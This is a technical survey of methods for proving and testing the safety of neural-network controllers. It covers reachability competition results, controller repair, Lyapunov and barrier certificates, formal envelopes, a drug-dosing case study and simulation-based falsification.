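All of these methods benefit from splitting the starting set. For example, cutting the range from −1 to 1 at zero makes the bounds on the two-neuron controller exact. Better shapes reduce the splitting needed. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), NNV cut the starting set of a simple pendulum into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds to prove the property, while JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds.

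### The ARCH competition

Developers compare these tools every year at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural network controllers, covering four tools and twelve benchmarks on one type of server. The organisers do not rank the tools. Developers choose settings for each benchmark, so an engineer who uses a tool on a new problem should expect to spend time on tuning that the results table does not show.

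The table gives times in seconds. A dash means that the tool reported neither a proof nor a violation for the full problem.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Outcome | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, stay within a box | 4 | 20 s | proved | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, reach a target (sigmoid controller) | 4 | 5 s | proved | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
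| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Vertical collision avoidance, 8 cases | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 3 proved, 5 violated | under 1 each | under 1 each | under 1 each (4 cases) | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | proved | – | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | violated | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | – |
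| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved | – | – | – | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | unsolved | – | – | – | – |

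immrax assumes that the controller responds continuously, so its results concern a slightly different closed loop. On attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues' results table marks immrax's answer as a violation, but their text reports a proof.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one is easier to verify because of how it was trained. The training algorithm for this robust controller adjusted the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the property about 180 times faster for the robust controller than for the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. Engineers who know they will have to verify a controller should probably take that into account during training.

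The returning tools settled the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. The main improvement was in the speed of JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model code. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the longer TORA problem and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. NNV did not take part in 2026, but other tools also settled all 15 cases it had settled in 2025.

The networks are small by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, yet two benchmarks remain unsolved. For spacecraft docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The starting set probably contributes too. The highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. JuliaReach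 succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

The cart-pole controller must balance a pole on a moving cart and, after eight seconds, hold the cart's position and the pole's angle within 0.001 of their targets. It acts 50 times a second, so looseness in the computed sets can build up over 500 decisions. CORA proved the property only after its developers cut each starting range to 40 percent of its width, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the original set by volume. JuliaReach's partial result on the quadrotor is much weaker because it covers starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the original volume.

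Even in some solved cases, the tools checked only part of the specification. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the aircraft must stay safe whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from an allowed set. The tools instead assumed that the pilot follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle value or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, they proved safety under the first rule and found a violation under the second. The second rule may not produce the worst case either, because a choice that looks bad now can trigger a better advisory a second later.

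### After a failed check

A failed check may mean that the controller is unsafe or that the computed reachable sets are too loose. Simulation can confirm that the controller is unsafe. CORA simulates runs from random starting states. If one breaks the specification, CORA computes a reachable set around that run, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors. If no run fails, engineers can split the starting set further, choose tighter settings or accept a smaller starting set.

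They can also change the controller, but the command that needs changing may come several steps before the failure. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is only 6 metres, no command can prevent a collision, so the repaired controller has to brake earlier.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) automates this search with a method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so the analysis doesn't need to approximate a network's output. When a computed set fails the check, ReachECO looks for another command that keeps it safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a command there that leaves a safe next step. It also records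 losing states, from which it has shown that failure is unavoidable.

Repairs for different failures can require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a single assignment that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then resumes the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. Any controller it returns has passed the check, but the original may still be safe if ReachECO stops without returning one.

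The researchers repaired all five cruise controllers. In each case the computed sets eventually stopped growing, which extended the proof to unlimited time. For starting gaps of up to 30, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds without recording losing states, 29 seconds with recording, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied the exact set of losing states in advance. On a harder version of the problem, also with the exact set supplied, ReachECO changed about 8 percent of the controller, while retraining on the failures changed 97 percent. Another retraining method, which was given only the definition of a collision, produced no controller that passed every simulated test.

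They also trained three docking controllers and verified them from a larger starting region than the competition's, for more than 850 steps, until the spacecraft had docked. This took between 15 minutes and just over an hour per controller. One needed no changes, and one that had passed every simulated run needed changes in 5 cells. The third, which had failed about a quarter of its runs from the starting region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. These results do not solve the competition benchmark, because the researchers replaced its network with a type that is easier to analyse.

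A third experiment used a car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller passed 1,000 simulated runs but failed the reachability check at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the check. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may have removed a rare danger there or merely worked around loose bounds, in which case the original controller was already safe and the change only made it possible to prove safety.

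ReachECO's guarantee depends on formulas that bound the plant's motion, which the researchers wrote separately for each benchmark. They derived the formulas for motion between readings with help from generative AI tools, then checked them by hand. All three plants have few state variables. The search takes a lot of computation when a repair has to reach many steps back.

### Short times, small starts and imperfect models

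A reachability proof normally holds only up to its time horizon. The cruise-control proof covers the five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake and does not rule out a collision after that. The next section covers proofs without a time limit.

The starting sets are often tiny as well. In the unicycle benchmark, the starting positions form a square 0.05 units on a side, and the heading and speed each vary by 0.01. JuliaReach took seven seconds to prove the property from this set. At that rate, covering an area of 10 by 10 units would take more than three days for a single narrow range of heading and speed. Covering every heading would take nearly six years. Parallel computers and larger starting sets would help, but each additional state variable multiplies the work.

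The proof also applies only to the plant model. When each command was held for a twentieth of a second, three tools proved that the single pendulum enters its safe range within half a second and stays there until the end of the first second. With continuous feedback, immrax found a starting state from which the same controller brings the pendulum into that range too late. The airplane model is much less realistic. Its mass, main moments of inertia and gravitational acceleration all equal 1, so the violations found in it are very weak evidence about real aircraft.

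Engineers can allow for model error by adding an unknown disturbance to the plant model. If the example becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w, with w anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, a system that starts between 6 and 8 reaches a state between 2.7 and 4.3 instead of between 2.9 and 4.1. The proof then covers every machine whose deviation from the model stays within that limit, and engineers have to establish the limit by measurement. They also have to check how the tool treats the disturbance. The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance of up to 0.0001, but JuliaReach modelled it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

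## Proving stability and lasting safety of a trained controller

A reachability proof covers only the time up to its horizon. To cover all later times, engineers look for a function of the state and prove that it satisfies a single inequality at every state in a region. The inequality then holds at every future step.

### Holding the network between two lines

In the one-number example, assume a verifier has shown that the network's command u lies between −0.7x and −0.3x for every x between −1 and 1. Since x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the next state is between 0.3 and 0.7 times the present one. The value of V = x² therefore falls by at least 51 percent at each step, and the state approaches the target from every starting point in that range.

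Control engineers call this pair of lines a sector bound. Near the target, it is stricter than the fixed error limit of 0.1 used earlier, which allowed the state to stay up to about 0.2 from the target. Inside the sector the error is at most 0.2|x|, which is zero at the target, so the network must output exactly zero there. Training alone rarely achieves this, but designers can subtract the network's output at the target, or analyse stability around the point where the loop actually settles.

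A single quadratic inequality expresses the sector:

(u + 0.7x)(−0.3x − u) ≥ 0

The two factors have the same sign exactly when u lies between the lines. The proof adds a multiple of this product to the change in V. With a multiplier of 2, the mixed terms cancel:

(x + u)² − x² + 2(u + 0.7x)(−0.3x − u) = −u² − 0.42x²

The product is never negative for the network's commands, so V falls by at least u² + 0.42x². Since |u| is at least 0.3|x|, this is at least 0.51x², the same 51 percent.

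This method is roundabout when the state is a single number, but the same algebra works with many states and neurons. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) gives every neuron its own sector and its own multiplier. V becomes a general quadratic function of the state, whose level sets (the states where V is at most some constant) are ellipsoids. The paper then uses a semidefinite program to search for V and all the multipliers together. Semidefinite programs are a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably at moderate sizes.

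The sectors have to be local. For any input z, tanh(z) lies between 0 and z, but this bound is too loose for the controller −0.7·tanh(x) because it allows a command of zero, which would leave the state unchanged. For x between −1 and 1, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x, so the command lies between −0.7x and −0.53x, which is enough to complete the proof.

Yin and colleagues therefore assume a range for the inputs to the first layer, use interval arithmetic to find the range of every later neuron, and compute a sector for each. A further condition in the program keeps the ellipsoid inside the assumed range. V falls everywhere in the ellipsoid, so the state cannot leave it, and the ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction. Widening the range to 3 in the tanh example leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but lowers the slope of the lower line from 0.76 to 0.33, which makes the decrease in V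 harder to prove.

This version requires a linear plant. A second theorem allows for time delays, unmodelled dynamics and some nonlinearities. Yin and colleagues illustrate the method on an inverted pendulum and on car steering with an uncertain actuator.

Quadratic constraints can fail to prove stability for loops that are stable, a weakness control engineers call conservatism. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses related constraints to design controllers and identifies conservatism as the drawback. The problem arises even with the two-neuron controller −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). A ReLU has slope 0 on one side of zero and slope 1 on the other, so its sector runs from 0 to 1 however small the input range. The sectors allow both neurons to output zero at once, in which case the state would not move. The method therefore cannot prove this loop stable, although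 V falls by 75 percent at every step.

### Sums of squares

Polynomials can describe a ReLU exactly. For any x, y = ReLU(x) is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0.

Write y₁ for ReLU(x) and y₂ for ReLU(−x). The equations give xy₁ = y₁² and xy₂ = −y₂², and substituting these into the change in V gives

x² − (x − 0.5y₁ + 0.5y₂)² = 0.75y₁² + 0.75y₂² + 0.5y₁y₂.

The right-hand side contains only squares and a product of two non-negative numbers, so it cannot be negative. One of the two outputs is always at least |x|, so V falls by at least 0.75x², which is the true figure. Sum-of-squares methods automate the search for rewritings like this one, also by solving a semidefinite program.

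The plant's equations have to be polynomial, and so does the description of each neuron. That rules out an exact treatment of tanh. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose a substitute,

1.171x/√(1 + (1.171x)²),

which has the same S shape and the same limits of −1 and 1 but satisfies polynomial equations. An engineer who plans to use this kind of proof can train the controller with the substitute from the start. Detailleur and colleagues also extend the method to controllers with internal memory. Earlier work of this kind had coped with up to several hundred neurons, although even a loop with a single neuron can be NP-hard to analyse in the worst case.

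They also give an example of a false proof. The loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) is unstable, yet for states between −0.5 and 0.5, the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 falls at every step. Starting from x = 0.25, V goes from 3.10 to 2.81 and then to 1.80, while the state doubles to 0.5 and then to 1. V is never negative, but the proof fails because V peaks at the target, x = 0, where it should be zero.

One remedy is to search only among functions that have their minimum at the target. Detailleur and colleagues enlarge the class of such functions. They also offer the alternative of proving that the region itself is invariant. The doubling loop fails that test immediately. Searching for V and the region together is too hard to do in one step, so their program solves a sequence of easier problems, each returning a region at least as large as the last.

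### Learning a Lyapunov function

Some stable loops have no quadratic Lyapunov function. If the example controller uses a gain of 2.5 for positive states and 1.5 for negative ones, each step multiplies positive states by −1.5 and negative states by −0.5. Starting from 1, the state moves to −1.5, 0.75 and then −1.125. Its distance from zero shrinks by a quarter every two steps, but x² rises from 1 to 2.25 on the first step.

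A small network can represent the lopsided function this loop needs:

V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x)

Engineers usually find the weights by counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner adjusts V until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on a set of sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them, and the learner adds any such state to its training data for the next round.

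If the learner starts with a = b = 1, the verifier returns x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.5. Raising a to 3 fixes this but creates a violation at x = −1, where V also rises from 1 to 1.5. With both states in the training data, the learner might produce a = 1.75 and b = 1. V now falls from 1.75 to 1.5 after x = 1, and from 1 to 0.875 after x = −1. Because the dynamics and V are linear on each side of zero, these two checks prove that V decreases for every nonzero x. The proof depends only on the verifier's last check, so it doesn't require trusting the learner.

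Chang, Roohi and Gao brought this approach to neural Lyapunov functions in 2019. Their training penalised violations of the conditions, and an SMT solver searched for counterexamples, returning one per round. In 2024 Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses fast bounds and splitting. They also treated output feedback, where the controller receives only part of the state. In 2025 Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang added a preliminary stage that estimates the region of attraction with Zubov's equation. The equation's solution is a Lyapunov function that stays below 1 inside the region and reaches 1 at its edge, so training can concentrate on states that return to the target.

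### Level sets and the gap at the target

Showing that a Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a box does not prove that every starting state in the box is safe. For example, the loop x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) can leave the box from −1 to 2. If it starts at 2, it moves to −1.8. V = x² falls from 4 to 3.24, but the state is now outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

The guarantee covers only a level set that fits inside the box, here V ≤ 1, or x between −1 and 1. Once the state is in that set, V cannot rise above 1, so the state stays there. Recent methods therefore require V to decrease only on the level set. This also allows a proof in some cases where requiring a decrease over the whole box would make one impossible, because the corners may contain states from which the loop diverges. In discrete time, the verifier must also show that the next state is in the box, since a learned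 V may also be 1 or less somewhere outside it.

The strict inequality V(g(x)) < V(x) is false at the target itself, because V is zero there and stays zero. Very close to the target, the inequality is true but almost impossible to verify. In the sector example, V falls by 0.51x², which is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ at x = 0.000001. Rounding errors, or the slack in any bound over a box containing zero, will exceed a decrease that small.

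Most verifiers leave out a small region around the target. Li and colleagues use a tolerance in their tutorial code instead:

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001

This proves that V eventually drops to about 0.00001, which for V = x² means a distance of about 0.0032 from the target. Without the 0.1·V(x) term, V could increase slightly at every step, and this bound would not follow. The result is an ultimate bound, so it shows that the state gets close to the target but not that it converges to it. If the loop is smooth at the target, an engineer can prove the remaining convergence with a standard stability test on the loop's linear approximation there.

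### Hyperlyve

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The kinks of a learned V divide the state space into flat-sided regions where V has a constant slope. Their tool starts in one region and crosses its faces into the neighbours until it has found them all. Later layers of the network only subdivide the regions of earlier layers, so many processors can work at once without coordinating.

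Checking that V is positive is then easy. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so the tool evaluates V at the corners of each region. For a plant in continuous time, the decrease condition becomes

dV/dt = (slope of V in the region) · f(x) < 0,

where f gives the closed loop's rate of change. Only f needs bounding, and Hyperlyve does this with the same kind of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses. α,β-CROWN has to bound V and f together over a whole box. Hyperlyve also returns a violation from every region that fails. For one early candidate it found 221 in under 12 seconds, which gives the learner far more to work with than a single state.

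The constant slope also helps near the target. If V is linear there, it falls in proportion to the distance from the target rather than to its square, so the numbers stay large enough to verify. Hyperlyve excludes only states whose coordinates are all within 0.000001 of the target's.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking the positivity of V and checking its decrease are both co-NP-complete. A single bad state refutes a candidate and can be confirmed quickly, but the time needed to prove a valid candidate correct can explode in the worst case, as with Reluplex. The result for the decrease condition holds even when the plant's equations are only quadratic.

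The table compares the total times, in seconds, of Hyperlyve and three other systems that learn and verify Lyapunov functions. Each run had a limit of one hour. Two of the other systems, Fossil and LyZNet, rely on the SMT solver dReal, and the third is the two-stage method of 2025.

| System | State variables | Network controller | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
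| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations, stable setting | 3 | no | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | yes | timeout | timeout | no usable certificate | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | no | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | no | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | no | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |
| Excluded distance from target | | | about 0.0001 | about 0.01 | about 0.1, rescaled | 0.000001 |

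The most impressive result is for the arm, whose controller has four layers of 64 neurons and whose state consists of two joint angles and their speeds. Yarbrough and colleagues gave the finished Lyapunov function to the two leading tools from the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. Neither could verify it within an hour, while Hyperlyve verified it in 143 seconds. On the Lorenz equations, though, Vibecheck was faster than Hyperlyve.

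Hyperlyve's developers ran this comparison and chose the systems, the network sizes and the time limit. Hyperlyve took 53 minutes on the arm, so a 50-minute limit would have made it time out too. Some of the rival systems can also design a controller, which Hyperlyve can't yet do. The ten-variable result comes from models of how an infection spreads through a network of connected groups, and these models contain no controller. The largest system with a neural network in the loop has four state variables.

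There is also a problem with how much Hyperlyve has proved. Yarbrough and colleagues say that it certifies the whole box, in contrast to methods that certify only a region of attraction. But the algorithm never checks that the state stays in the box. One of their test systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

on a box from −10 to 10 in both variables. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ initially grows at 90 units per second. Solving the equations shows that it peaks at about 8,100 before returning. This system happens to be stable everywhere, so the state does come back, but a Lyapunov function checked only on the box cannot prove it. In general the certificate covers the largest level set inside the box, which may be much smaller. The epidemic models escape this objection, because the infected share of a group cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.

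### Barrier functions

Stability alone does not keep the loop out of forbidden states. For that, engineers need a barrier function h that meets three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
- h(g(x)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) ≥ 0

In continuous time, engineers usually replace the last condition with dh/dt ≥ −c·h(x) for some positive c, so that h can fall only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The target causes no difficulty here because h can be well above zero there. The condition is now hardest to meet at the edge of the safe set, where h is zero.

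Finding h takes some knowledge of the plant. In the earlier braking example, the obvious choice is the gap d to the vehicle ahead, but it fails the third condition, because the car closing at 10 metres per second with a gap of 6 metres cannot avoid a crash. Subtracting the stopping distance, which is v²/10 at a closing speed of v, gives a function that works:

h = d − v²/10

Under full braking, both terms shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. The car that cannot stop in time has h = −4, so it is outside the safe set before it crashes.

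Learners and verifiers can search for h as they do for a Lyapunov function. A controller can also use h during operation to correct dangerous commands.

### Proving an envelope first

A safety proof that uses a barrier function still depends on the particular network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) separate the proof from the network with a method called VerSAILLE. They begin with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in every state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever.

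Suppose the car's controller picks a closing acceleration between −5 and 2 metres per second squared every tenth of a second. The envelope permits a command if the gap will still be at least the stopping distance at the end of that interval. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared shrinks the gap by 1.01 metres and raises the speed to 10.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.40 metres, so the envelope permits the command only if the gap is at least 11.41 metres.

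An engineer writes the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Guiding the proof by hand takes skill, and a program called KeYmaera X checks every step. The proof can leave quantities such as braking power as symbols, and it also covers the motion between decisions.

VerSAILLE then converts the envelope into a specification that the network must issue a permitted command in every state inside the safe set. This specification concerns a single decision, so a network verifier can check it without analyzing the control loop over time. However, the car's envelope includes the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic, a sound and complete tool that handles polynomial constraints on piecewise linear networks.

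Applied to vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, the method proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, compared with ten seconds in the ARCH benchmark. In unsafe scenarios, it listed all the regions of counterexamples. Engineers still have to interpret such a list with care, because an envelope can be stricter than necessary and a command it forbids does not always lead to a collision.

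Because the hard manual proof is separate from the check on the network, it remains valid after the network is retrained, and only the check has to be run again.

### A drug pump that never overdoses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar plan for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much damages the kidneys, and too little fails to clear the infection. The paper cites a clinical study in which the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7 percent of patients.

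The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Every 12 hours it reads the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. In the patient model, the concentration from a dose D rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body removes it:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The exponentials look awkward for a network verifier, but the peak of this curve is simply proportional to the dose. If m is the peak concentration per milligram, the network has to satisfy

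c + m·D ≤ the safe limit

for every measured concentration c up to the limit and every allowed value of the other inputs. This is linear in both c and D.

With illustrative absorption and elimination rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres, the drug concentration from a 1,000-milligram dose peaks at 15.5 milligrams per litre after 2.6 hours. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the patient is already at 8, the network may give at most 775 milligrams.

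One such inequality covers any number of doses. By the time of the next dose, all the earlier ones are past their peaks, so what remains of them can only decline. After the new dose, the total concentration is therefore at most the concentration just measured plus the new dose's peak, and the inequality keeps that sum within the limit. The same argument applies to each later dose. Sirman and colleagues prove this in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and use Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to verify the inequality itself. A language called Vehicle generates both problems from one specification, which removes the risk that the two tools prove things about subtly different systems.

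The link between the tools is still a weak point because Rocq has to assume that Marabou's answer is correct. Vehicle provides no proof for Rocq to check, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole result. Marabou also does not handle some non-strict inequalities well. The researchers worked around this by requiring the dose to be nearly zero whenever the concentration is within 1 percent of the limit, and by treating those doses as zero.

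The theorem has a gap. Its total includes the drug from the modelled doses but leaves out the drug already in the patient's blood at the start, which influences only the first dose. This looks easy to fix, since that initial amount also declines and the same argument works with it included.

A bigger worry is that the model assumes patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe systemic infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The approach should work for an intravenous drip with a different formula for the peak, but the published proof covers a treatment that doctors would not use. This is a failure of validation, which checking the proof in Rocq could not have revealed.

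The specification also only covers overdose, so a controller that gives every patient just a trace of the drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The case study therefore demonstrates a proof method, not a usable pump.

### What a certificate depends on

All these certificates assume a plant model, but they tolerate some errors in it much better than others. If the actuator in the sector example multiplies every command by an unknown factor, the state still converges for any positive factor up to about 2.8. A constant disturbance of 0.1 does more harm, because the state is then guaranteed only to stay within 0.33 of the target. For the patient above, a true volume of 40 litres instead of 50 would raise the concentration from 8 to 23, over the limit of 20, even though the network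 met its specification exactly.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. In the sector example, a sensor error of up to 0.05 can leave the state up to 0.05 away from the target, which may be acceptable. The dosing example has no margin at the limit, so a reading of 8 when the true concentration is 10 leads to a peak of up to 22. When some state variables have no sensor, the controller needs an estimator, and the estimator's errors become extra state variables in the proof.

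Verification takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 boxes for the robot arm and a trillion for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Hyperlyve avoids such grids, but the number of regions it must check also grows rapidly. Listing the 6.4 million regions of one network with eight inputs took almost 16 minutes, and checking them at the speed Hyperlyve achieved on the arm would take another three and a half days.

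The proof holds only for the exact weights that the verifier checked. An adaptive controller needs a Lyapunov function that includes the learning. For a trained controller that is updated occasionally, engineers can leave some slack in the Lyapunov inequality, but they should still rerun the verifier after every update, because a small change in the weights can greatly change the output somewhere in the range.

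## Testing in simulation and the search for failures

When a plant is too complex for a proof, engineers can run the controller in simulation and look for failures. A simulator can include details that proofs usually leave out, such as a bending airframe, measured aerodynamic data or a pilot's reaction time. It can also run the real control software or connect to the real flight computer (hardware in the loop), which exposes timing and rounding errors that wouldn't appear in a model of the network. Engineers can replay and study each flight that fails, but a flight without a failure only shows that the controller handled that one flight.

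### Random testing

Monte Carlo testing draws starting states and disturbances at random, runs the simulation and counts the failures. It works well for estimating the rate of fairly common failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, cite a comparison between ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its predecessor, TCAS. Over about 75 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, was 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X.

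Random testing does badly when a failure needs an unusual combination of inputs. In one standard benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Holding the throttle fully open breaks the limit, but a random draw hardly ever sets the throttle high at every moment that matters. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which gives the results of a yearly competition, reports that random testing found no violation in any of ten attempts, each of 1,500 simulations.

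### Falsification

Falsification uses an optimiser to search for a violation. Engineers first write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually" over stated periods. A program can then compute a robustness value for each run, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. For the speed limit,

robustness = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

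*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives two example runs in which the throttle has seven settings spread over 50 seconds. With the throttle fully open for the first three settings and closed for the rest, the car reaches 119.6 and the robustness is 0.42. With it fully open for all seven, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21. A pass-or-fail test would not show that the first run came close to failing, but the optimiser can use the robustness score to choose its next run.

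For longer requirements, "always" takes the lowest margin over the period and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

These rules can hide information from the optimiser. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four. Its robustness is the larger of

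highest engine speed − 3,000 and 35 − highest car speed.

If the engine speed reaches 3,500, the score is 500 whether the car's speed reaches 20 or 60, so the score gives the optimiser no information about the car's speed. The tool ForeSee avoids this by scoring selected parts of the requirement and treating the others as simply true or false.

The tools also choose their next run in different ways. Ψ-TaLiRo builds a statistical model of the score. ATheNA combines the robustness with a second score that engineers design by hand for each problem. FReaK fits a simpler model of the whole system to the runs so far, computes that model's worst trajectory, and tries the same inputs on the original simulator. The last step is necessary because the simpler model may fail where the original does not. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which also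 keeps inputs that increase coverage of the network. Coverage can direct a search toward behaviour that earlier runs missed, although it is weak evidence of safety.

### Results on neural controllers

Four of the competition's requirements concern neural controllers. In three of them, a network moves a levitating magnet to a commanded position. The first requires the magnet to return to within a tolerance of that position soon after leaving it, and stay there for one second. At a commanded position of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. The second widens the tolerance to 0.085, which makes a violation harder to find. The third sets limits on how the magnet first overshoots and then settles near 2. The fourth requires a network with internal memory to keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds.

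The table shows how many of ten attempts found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful attempts. The competition allowed up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. LLM-Falsifier, developed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, had a limit of 100.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | Ψ-TaLiRo | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, narrow tolerance | 10 (39) | 10 (322) | 10 (367) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
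| Magnet, wide tolerance | not run | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 0 |
| Magnet, overshoot and settling | not run | 0 | 0 | 10 (192) | 10 (1) |
| Steam condenser | not run | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

On the first requirement, random testing needed far fewer simulations than two of the optimisers. A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists. In the condenser results, five competition tools found no violation in 50 attempts, with a combined limit of 75,000 simulations, while FReaK found one after an average of 45 simulations.

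LLM-Falsifier uses a language model to propose each run. The prompt includes the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of recent runs, including the moment that determined the score. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements tested, and it always found a violation of the car's speed limit on the first run. Names such as "throttle" help a language model guess what to try, but they reveal little about the errors in a trained network. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on only one of the four requirements involving neural networks, though a larger budget might have helped.

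That one success needs checking, because LLM-Falsifier found a violation on its first run in every attempt, while FReaK needed an average of 192 runs and four other tools found none. The competition restricts the commanded position to between 1.95 and 2.05, and a wider range would make the requirement much easier to violate. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also list random testing as finding nothing on the last three requirements, whereas Khandait and colleagues report that nobody ran it on those three.

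### Searching for the most probable failure

A falsifier looks for the worst violation, which may require disturbances that almost never occur together. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable path to a failure. A learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives a reward if the run ends in a collision, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not. At each step, the agent also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.

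Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely paths have higher totals. One gust with a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9, while three gusts, each with a probability of 0.2, together contribute −4.8. If both paths end in a collision, the agent therefore gets a higher total from the three gusts.

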